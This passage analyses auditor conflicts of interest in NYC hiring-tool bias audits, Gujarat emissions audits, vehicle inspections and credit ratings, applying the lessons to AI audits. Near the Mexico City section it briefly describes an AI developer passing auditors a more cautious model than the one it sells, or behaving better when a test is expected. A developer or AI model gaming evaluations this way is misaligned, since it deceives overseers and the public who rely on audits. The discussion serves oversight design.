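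Two interviewees said that wider consulting paid better than the audit, which a client buys at most once a year. Because such work can make an auditor lenient, US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. But some interviewees argued that keeping their distance from clients would make their audits worse. One had to work closely with clients to improve their record-keeping before there was anything reliable to measure. Others refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should give a verdict and not advice.

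The accountancy and consulting firms that work on Europe's platform audits were absent from this market, possibly because it was so small. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. It found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports and BABL AI produced 16%, so three firms accounted for more than half. If each report cost $5,000, the price in the earlier small-business example, all 44 would have brought in $220,000, an average of $20,000 per auditor over sixteen months. Auditors presumably also did unpublished work, but few firms could cover their costs with the published audits alone.

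The rules on sharing data also reduce the number of audits. They let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so one analysis can serve many of the vendor's customers. Gerchick and colleagues found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results repeated without explanation. Audits posted by the airline JetBlue, Citizens bank, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seemed to share some underlying analysis. All the duplicates came from DCI Consulting Group, and all but one involved tools from HireVue, which sells video interviews and tests. Pooling may be an innocent explanation, but a Burlington applicant who reads these results can't tell how many of the people counted applied to Burlington.

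### Turning the audit into software

Because the city specified the calculation, a seller can automate nearly all of it. The client uploads a spreadsheet listing each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and result. The program calculates the share of applicants selected in each group, divides each share by the highest one, and puts the results in a table that the client can post on its website. A competent programmer could write the core of this program in an afternoon, and running it for one more client costs almost nothing.

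Some sellers also turned the table into a visual display. Warden AI, which sells bias testing, produced an "assurance dashboard" for the hiring-software company Beamery. Gerchick and colleagues report that it marks results green, yellow or red, and that every result for the audited tool was green, for "clear". The audit used only test data, so the colours did not describe outcomes for real applicants. Warden AI also has a commercial interest in clients liking the display, since Beamery can show it to its own customers.

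With automated audits, an employer could rerun the calculation every week and notice that an update had made its tool worse, which an annual audit might miss for months. Cheap software also makes the audit affordable for a small company. But the software can only divide the numbers it is given. Someone still has to check whether the spreadsheet contains the right applicants, whether "selected" means something good, and what cutoff the employer actually uses between an interview and a rejection. These checks require most of the skill in an audit, and an auditor who has to match the price of a program will be tempted to skip them.

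### Invented applicants and missing ones

About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind of data the other 9% used.

In at least one audit that used test data, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so in a large enough sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Another audit's test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. A reader who saw only the table might take either result as evidence that the tool is unbiased.

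Auditors who used real records often had difficulty getting them. The employer hires the auditor, but the software company usually holds the data, and the law doesn't require the company to hand it over. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had to argue with software companies over confidentiality agreements, and one described the software company as the only adversary in the process. One client had no records of its applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were women because half the country is. The city forbids such guesses, but auditors said they still happened, sometimes based on applicants' names.

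The auditor also has a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor's incentives could do the most damage here, because the published arithmetic would be correct and nobody outside could see which rows were missing.

Even honest auditors lack data on applicants who don't state their sex or race. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. The city requires auditors to report how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the ratios.

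Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. Call the number of applicants of unknown group *x*. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *k*. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes, depending on whether the tool had rejected all of them or selected all of them:

*k* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ *selection rate* ≤ (*k* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

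Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's true rate would be 40 / 150, or about 0.27, and their ratio about 0.53. If all 50 were women whom the tool selected, their rate would be 90 / 150 = 0.6 and their ratio 1.2. Women would then have the highest rate, and the auditor should compare men with them instead. A published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either serious discrimination against women or a modest advantage for them.

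If the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case and unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The employer doesn't know the sex of these 50 people, but it knows how many of them the tool selected, and an auditor could use that number to narrow the range. Suppose the tool selected 20. In the worst case for women, all 30 rejected applicants were women and none of the 20 selected were, which gives a rate of 40 / 130 and a ratio of about 0.62 if the top rate stays at 0.5. In the best case, the 20 were women and the 30 were not, and the ratio is 1. Adding one line to the table would therefore narrow the range from 0.53–1.2 to 0.62–1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing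 the number selected, but the city doesn't require it.

Some auditors and their clients nevertheless described the results confidently. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version didn't say how many people in each group the tool had assessed. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their reports.

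### How the city checked

The department relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, which was a poor choice because applicants who never learn that software rejected them can't complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". Even when people tried to complain, their complaints often didn't reach the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never got to the department.

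The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it made these judgements. The city might have rejected some of the 17 potential problems after investigating, but many breaches of this law take little expertise to spot. In 86% of the audits they examined, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date on which the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it.

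Writing in 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. A careful auditor in those two years therefore had little to offer a client that a careless competitor couldn't offer for less. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking companies to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could matter a lot, because an official who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the law covers it.

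The department also got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and predicts that algorithmic decisions will be among its targets. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, but it does not fix the audit itself.

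### Was it a useful first attempt?

One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The comparison has some merit. Another interviewee said clients went through something like the stages of grief when they saw their numbers, at first hoping they had sent the wrong data and eventually accepting the results. Some audits gave a company its first single document explaining how its hiring system worked, and staff who had never been asked about AI began to comment on it. Researchers were also able to find the law's faults because of the public record it created.

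The best evidence that the audits revealed something is that 53% of those in Gerchick and colleagues' collection disclosed at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Employers and software companies were evidently willing to publish some unflattering numbers. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios rather than audits, and found that only nine of the 386 in their 13 distinct reports were below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because nine low ratios scattered at random among 13 reports would leave about half of the reports with at least one.

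A low ratio isn't always a sign of bias, either. If a tool ignores race and selects half of all applicants, it will still select three or fewer people from a group of 10 about 17% of the time by chance. That gives the group a ratio of 0.6 or less against a top rate of 0.5. With five groups of that size, there is about a 61% chance that at least one ratio falls below 0.8. Some of the 53% may have published low ratios that arose by chance, while other audits with good ratios may have hidden real discrimination behind a median or a large amount of missing data. Employers had no duty to investigate either possibility, and the published tables don't show whether anyone repaired a tool.

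Three changes would improve the law, but each would be much less useful without the others. The easiest is better enforcement, which the city seems to have started on. Alone, it would give employers a stronger reason to change the weights in their hiring process until the law no longer applied. To close that gap, the law would have to cover any tool that affects who advances, whatever weight the employer gives it. This would produce many more reports, but they would still use the median score as the cut-off and leave out applicants whose demographic group is unknown. A better calculation would use each employer's real cut-off and show the uncertainty.

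The effect of the auditors' incentives is harder to determine. The employer or the software company pays for the audit and usually chooses the auditor, and the auditor stayed the same in nearly all of the 13 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could follow from 2023 to 2024. But none of the three research teams repeated an auditor's measurements on the original records, so nobody knows how many auditors chose favourable data. The known failures don't require dishonesty, because an employer could hire a scrupulous auditor, follow every rule and still publish a table from which applicants could learn almost nothing.

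Other states have regulated AI in employment without requiring audits. Since January 2026, a separate Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires written notices instead of bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, so an employer there who buys a test will want one that an opposing lawyer can't easily discredit.

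## When the audited company chooses and pays: emissions testing

The researchers who studied New York City's hiring audits couldn't check whether the auditors were honest, but economists have better evidence about emissions testing. Owners of factories and cars often choose and pay the private firm that tests their emissions, and a second measurement can show whether the firm reported the first one honestly.

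### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client's factory pollutes more than the law allows. She can report the failure or write a false pass. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches a false pass, and *D* what she would then lose, such as her licence and the income it brings. Let *s* be the amount by which a bad report raises her chance of losing the client, and *V* the profit she expects from that client in future. A false pass costs her *q* × *D* on average, and an honest report costs her *s* × *V*. She therefore has a financial reason to be honest if

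*q* × *D* ≥ *s* × *V*

Suppose a client is worth $300 to an emissions tester, and reporting a failure raises her chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Reporting it then costs her $150 on average. She would lose $2,000 if caught giving a false pass. If the regulator catches 2% of false passes, lying costs her $40 on average, so she lies. If it catches 20%, lying costs her $400 on average, so she reports the failure. The two costs are equal when the regulator catches 7.5%.

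The state could instead leave *q* at 2% and assign auditors to factories. A factory could then no longer replace its auditor, so *s* would be zero, and even a small risk of being caught would outweigh what the auditor would lose by being honest.

This makes assignment look like a complete remedy, but the formula leaves out two temptations. The client could offer her a bribe, *b*. She could also save the cost of the measurements, *e*, by staying at home and inventing them. With both included, honesty pays if

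*q* × *D* ≥ *s* × *V* + *b* + *e*

If the measurements cost $100, an assigned auditor who invents them saves $100 and risks an average loss of $40. She would probably report a pass, since a failure would lead to questions. So assigning auditors works only if someone also checks their readings often enough, or punishes them heavily enough for faking, to make the measurements worth taking.

### Gujarat's audits before the reform

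The Indian state of Gujarat has had this kind of market since 1996, when its High Court ordered certain heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court foresaw the conflict of interest and set safeguards. An audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and had to get a new certificate from the regulator every two years. It could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

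*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. The regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. Companies asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports, but they lost.

Low audit prices suggested that many auditors were skipping measurements. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area they studied, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A plant that only wanted a pass had no reason to complain about skipped measurements, and an auditor who took every sample would have had to charge more for a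 report the plant was less likely to want.

Auditor shopping can corrupt a market even if few clients ask anyone to lie. Plants look for cheap auditors who won't cause trouble, so auditors who want the work learn to charge little and raise few problems. A reputation for leniency then attracts other clients, so an auditor who writes an honest report can lose more than the one client she offends.

### The experiment

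In 2009 the regulator and the researchers began a two-year trial of a different system on 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings through backchecks, which measured the same pollutants again at the same points in the plant. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges' licences covered a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

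In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They averaged the gaps between each auditor's readings and the backchecks across nine pollutants, so that a consistent bias counted more than a single odd reading. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

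### More honest reports and less pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney smoke, but according to the backchecks, 59% did.

The auditors had also reported suspiciously similar numbers. They put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range in which the backchecks found only 19%. A figure just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking implausibly low. The auditors reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a typical figure was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

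Across all the pollutants that Duflo and colleagues compared, 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some misreporting continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

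About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). In a research summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28%.

The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution but often stayed above the limit.

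The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when the plant was less than 50% over the limit. Very dirty plants therefore had much more to lose from an honest report than plants slightly over the limit.

The average also depends heavily on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect. The researchers think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of breaking the rules and their other samples were also very dirty. But the evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell.

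### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues tested assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay as one package, so they can't separate the effects of each. There were too few plants to test each one alone, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone anyway. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central fund would only change who paid for a lenient report. Without backchecks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings, or pass some of it to the client. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still be tempted to skip it.

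Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. As soon as it began, the pollution that auditors in the new system reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, though that seems unlikely. Weaker evidence suggests that backchecks also had an effect. When auditors in the old system learned that someone had recently checked one of their plants, their other reports became more accurate.

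The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits, though they left out some of what the plants spent on cleaning up.

Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015. India's government issued national rules on environmental audits in August 2025. These rules also assign registered auditors to projects at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat results support the national rules only to the extent that officials also check the auditors'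 readings and ensure that fees cover the work.

### Some honest auditors survived

Not every auditor in the old system cheated. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 of the auditors that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen had reported too little pollution on average, but for eight of these the gap was small enough to be chance. The worst auditor reported readings 1.5 standard deviations too low.

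The more accurate auditors also seemed to earn more. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, and plants that hired the more accurate auditor faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers think relatively clean plants paid for strict auditors to convince the regulator that they were clean. This explanation is plausible, although the group was so small that the pay difference could be due to chance. A careful AI developer might likewise choose a strict auditor if regulators or customers could tell which auditors were strict.

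The same auditors often also sold environmental advice. In 2010, 44% of the plants in the old system hired a consultant, paying an average of 34,000 rupees, more than they paid for an audit. Some auditors may have been willing to lose money on an audit to get consulting work.

### New York's garages compete to pass cars

If Gujarat's auditors were lenient because they feared losing clients, auditors with more competitors should be more lenient. New York State's vehicle inspections offer a way to check this. Car owners there choose a private garage for the emissions test, and the state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They can compete on convenience and service, but many owners care most about passing.

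*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, which gives a rough value for *s*. In the paper's example, servicing and repairs on a typical car, a Jeep, cost about $2,200 a year, and about half of that was gross profit. If *s* is 0.11 and the owner would have had all of this work done at the garage, *s* × *V* is about $120 for the first year alone, several times the price of the test.

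A garage could also get immediate repair work from a car it failed, which gave it a reason to be strict. But the owner could take the car to another garage for a second test, and could get a one-year exemption after spending $450 on repairs, so the garage couldn't count on much of this income.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers controlled for the car's model, age and mileage and the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had around three times that effect.

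Areas with many garages might differ from areas with few in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues also checked facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also didn't affect the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

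Competition seems to have made mechanics more lenient only where the test left them room to cheat. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase those codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the engine, and the car must be driven some distance before they are ready again. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators not ready, while newer cars could have only one, which made cheating much harder. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect for the newer ones.

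Nearby rivals increased leniency about four times as much at newly opened garages as at established ones. Where new garages had no rivals nearby, they passed slightly fewer cars than established garages did. But new garages had few regular customers and couldn't attract more with a low introductory price. If a law fixes the price of an audit but lets the company choose its auditor, auditors may therefore just compete on leniency instead of price.

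These results are less direct than Gujarat's because nobody retested the cars. Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from patterns in the pass rates. The state inspected every garage at least once in 2010, sometimes undercover, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. But inspecting a garage doesn't recheck the cars it has already passed, and the pattern persisted despite the inspections.

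Competition can also make companies behave better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Both findings can be true if the effect of competition depends on what customers want. Customers may avoid a company that mistreats its workers, but the owner of a smoky car benefits from a dishonest test while other people breathe the smoke.

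### Bribery in Mexico City

Mexico City's government made its vehicle emissions test much harder to falsify, but technicians still cheated. In 2003, car owners in the city's Federal District had to pass the test twice a year at any of 80 licensed centres. A computer read the exhaust gases directly, so technicians couldn't type in a result. Surveillance cameras monitored the centres, and officials inspected the centres without notice.

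But technicians typed in the car's registration details. For a bribe, they could enter a dirty car's details and then test a clean "donor car" again in its place. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimates that 9.6% of car owners paid about $20 to cheat this way. The official fee was $16, so a guaranteed pass cost little more than one extra attempt.

Oliva used test readings to detect the fraud without catching anyone in the act. If two different cars go through the same lane one after the other and have nearly identical readings for four gases, the exhaust probably came from one car. Oliva's 2012 draft reports evidence of this pattern at 63 of the 80 centres. This is consistent with a 2002 newspaper investigation in which reporters took a dirty car to seven centres and six sold them a pass.

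Customers paid the bribe, *b* in the formula, on the spot, so these technicians, unlike Gujarat's auditors, had a reason to cheat even without the prospect of future business. Assigning cars to centres at random would have made it harder for owners to find a corrupt technician, but most centres were willing to cheat, so owners would still have found one easily.

The fraud was also hard to stop. In June 2016 the government announced new measures against corruption at the centres, three months after the area's first air-quality alert in 13 years, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016).

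An AI developer could do the equivalent of using a donor car by giving the auditor a more cautious version of its chatbot than the one it sells. The auditor would then record genuine answers from the wrong model. To rule this out, the auditor needs proof that the model it tests is the one being sold, with the same settings. Even then, a company that knows when a test is coming can behave better during it. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to run cleanly in laboratory tests.

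### How much of this applies to AI audits

The laws in Illinois and New York City create similar incentives, because they also let clients choose and pay their auditors, and careful auditors may have to compete with cheaper ones. Gujarat's old system had staff qualifications and compulsory rotation, so its experience is also a warning against relying on those safeguards.

Regulators could borrow one cheap test right away by comparing the price of an audit with the cost of doing it. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a light audit of a frontier developer costs at least $300,000. If auditors sold such audits for $50,000, a regulator should ask which parts they had left out.

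Backchecks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a backchecker could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, so a large and consistent gap was good evidence that the auditor had cheated. The city could backcheck a hiring audit if it obtained the original records and repeated the calculation. Parts of a frontier compliance audit could also be backchecked, such as whether a developer ran a promised test on the right model before release.

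But risk discovery has no agreed instrument, and the result depends on the tester's skill and luck. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and a competent tester has a 40% chance of finding it in three weeks. An honest auditor will miss it 60% of the time, so a second tester with the same, independent chance will find a flaw the auditor missed in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases. If a dishonest auditor never looked, the second tester will find it in 40% of cases. The second tester is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely to contradict a dishonest auditor as an honest one. For an instrument that detects 95% of violations, the two figures are about 5% and 95%, and the ratio is 20.

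A regulator that revoked an AI auditor's licence whenever a backcheck contradicted its report would punish many honest auditors. The regulator could instead average over many backchecks, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A full team there visited 15 plants three times a year and could expect about nine backchecks, each covering several pollutants. An AI auditor with two developers as clients may write only two reports a year, which would leave few backchecks to average.

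Having few clients also weakens the threat of losing a licence. If an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and would lose all of them when caught, then *D* is *n* × *V*, and the original condition for honesty simplifies to

*q* ≥ *s* / *n*

When *s* is 0.5, an auditor with 15 clients has a reason to be honest if the regulator catches at least 3.3% of false passes. For an auditor with two clients, the regulator must catch at least 25%. A large accountancy firm has more to lose, because a scandal could damage its other business.

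On the other hand, a market with few auditors has less of the competition that made New York's garages lenient. Duflo and colleagues note that concern for reputation can do more to keep auditors honest in concentrated markets, but that very concentrated markets in the United States have still produced unreliable reports when nobody supervised them, as in credit rating.

Random assignment has a drawback in AI that it mostly lacked in Gujarat. It mattered little there which honest auditor took a water sample, but one tester may find a flaw in a chatbot that most others would miss. A random draw could give a developer an auditor who has never examined a similar model. Replacing the previous auditor would also waste what they had learned about the developer's systems. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. California's proposed ASSURE Act, which would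 have the state assign evaluators to developers, would face the same problem.

A regulator could check an auditor's skill and honesty together by planting a flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever relies on the report secretly changes something and watches whether the inspector notices. For AI, a regulator might have a developer hide a known weakness in a test copy of its model before the auditor arrives. An auditor who missed several easy flaws would be either careless or incompetent, and the regulator wouldn't need to know which. The test would be a weaker measure of the auditor's ability to find dangers nobody had thought of.

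Even an accurate audit report changes little if the company faces no consequences for a bad result. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, yet plants slightly over the pollution limit barely responded to better audits. If New York City assigned the auditors of hiring tools and checked their work, applicants would see more accurate tables, but the city would still have no penalty for a bad impact ratio.

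## When the law makes a good verdict valuable: credit ratings

The New York City and Illinois laws mainly require that a report exists, so clients look for one that is cheap and causes no trouble. New York City gives an employer no legal reward for a good impact ratio, and Illinois gives an AI developer none for a favourable audit. By contrast, US financial rules for decades let banks, insurers and other investors hold a bond on easier terms, or hold it at all, only if a recognised agency had rated it highly enough. A good rating was therefore worth money to the borrower even if investors learned nothing from it.

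### What a rating is and who pays for it

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower (the "issuer") is to repay it. The agencies S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for bonds already in default. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "junk". Each step on the scale is called a "notch".

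The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, who could pass them on to others. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying was spreading, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond cost up to $212,500.

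Issuers want high ratings because these let them borrow at lower interest rates. Issuers also buy the ratings, which creates the same conflict of interest as when Gujarat's factories hired their own pollution auditors. But rating agencies also need investors to trust them. If investors stop believing an agency, its ratings no longer lower issuers' interest rates, and issuers have no reason to buy them. A former Moody's executive said in 1995 that the agency's track record was its "bread and butter".

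### Ratings with the force of law

In the 1930s, US bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to set capital requirements for brokers, the amount of their own money they had to keep available to absorb losses. It also created a list of agencies whose ratings counted. The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* reports that regulators had written ratings into hundreds of rules by the end of the century. The list became a barrier to new agencies, as the economist Lawrence White told the US Senate, and by the end of 2000 only Moody's, S&P and Fitch were on it.

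In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy concluded that the agencies had started to sell a different product, which he called a regulatory licence. This is the value a rating has because the law gives its holder a benefit, whatever information the rating carries. An insurer that needs an investment-grade bond has to buy one with the required rating, even if it thinks the agency is incompetent. The title's comparison is to two television film critics, whose advice people would stop taking if it were consistently bad. Partnoy used the regulatory licence to explain how agencies could grow so profitable while telling investors little that bond prices hadn't already revealed.

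### When it pays to stop investigating

Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) modeled this idea mathematically in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. In their model, if the legal benefit of a high rating is large enough, an agency makes more money by giving high ratings than by finding out which bonds deserve them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. An agency has 100 bonds to rate, of which 60 are safe and 40 are risky, and investigating each one costs it $100,000. If it investigates and gives the top rating only to safe bonds, investors learn which bonds are safe and accept a lower interest rate on them, which is worth $400,000 to each safe issuer. The law gives the issuer of any top-rated bond a further benefit, *L*. The agency is powerful enough to charge issuers the full value of their rating.

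An agency that investigates earns 60 × ($400,000 + *L*) and spends $10 million on the investigations. If an agency gives all 100 bonds the top rating without investigating, investors learn nothing, so it can charge only *L* per bond. But it collects that fee on all 100 bonds and has no costs.

| Legal benefit per bond (*L*) | Profit from investigating | Profit from approving everything |
|---|---|---|
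| $0 | $14 million | $0 |
| $200,000 | $26 million | $20 million |
| $350,000 | $35 million | $35 million |
| $600,000 | $50 million | $60 million |

More generally, let *g* be the share of bonds that are safe, *i* the value of the information to a safe issuer, and *c* the cost of investigating a bond. Approving everything is more profitable when

*L* > (*g* × *i* − *c*) / (1 − *g*)

Investors in this example know that the agency has stopped investigating, and they buy the bonds anyway because the rating lets them hold less capital. The public loses, because the rule was supposed to make banks and insurers hold more capital against risky bonds.

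In Opp and colleagues' model, a small legal benefit can make ratings more or less informative, depending on the mix of issuers. Ratings can improve because a larger reward for each high rating also gives the agency a stronger reason not to overlook a good bond.

The cost of investigating matters too. If *c* in the example rises from $100,000 to $200,000, the legal benefit needed to make the agency stop investigating falls from $350,000 to $100,000. The same rule could therefore do little harm to the ratings of ordinary company bonds, which an analyst can check against published accounts, but ruin the ratings of complicated securities.

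### Measuring the licence

The value of a regulatory licence is hard to measure because a good rating normally brings both information and legal benefits. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found a case in which only the legal benefits changed. DBRS, a Canadian agency, was already rating many companies when the SEC added it to its list of recognised agencies in February 2003. Investors could read DBRS's ratings before and after that date, but the ratings counted under the rules only afterwards.

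After recognition, borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS had rated higher than the other agencies had. A DBRS rating one notch better was associated with a 0.39-percentage-point fall in the interest rate investors demanded. On a $500 million bond, that is $1.95 million a year, about nine times S&P's one-off fee for rating it. The effect was larger for bonds near the border between investment grade and junk, where an extra notch could change which investors were allowed to buy. Recognition may also have raised some investors' opinion of DBRS, but that wouldn't easily explain why the effect was larger near this legal border.

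These results show that issuers gained from the licence, but not whether it made the agencies careless. To test that, Behr, Kisgen and Taillard compared Moody's ratings from before and after the SEC's 1975 rules. Companies with the same rating were more likely to default or do badly if Moody's had assigned the rating after the change. This fits Partnoy's argument, but the agencies had also switched to charging issuers not long before, and comparing two periods can't fully separate the two causes.

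Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, reviewed the evidence on inflated ratings and blamed payment by issuers more than the licence. The two causes can work together, because the licence makes a high rating more valuable and the payment system lets issuers reward the agency for giving them one. If regulators had relied on ratings that investors paid for, investors could still have wanted inflated ratings to reduce their own capital requirements, but issuers couldn't have taken their business to another agency.

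### More agencies, higher grades

Many politicians and regulators expected competition to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by checking whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more in industries where Fitch was becoming a serious rival. Fitch was a minor agency until the 1990s. In a typical industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

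Their ratings rose in those industries. A typical difference in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-notch improvement for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers controlled for each company's finances and lasting differences between companies. The ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

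Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to worsen anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked for this by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the changes, and got similar results. They also found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch was strong, so defaults there hadn't become harder to foresee.

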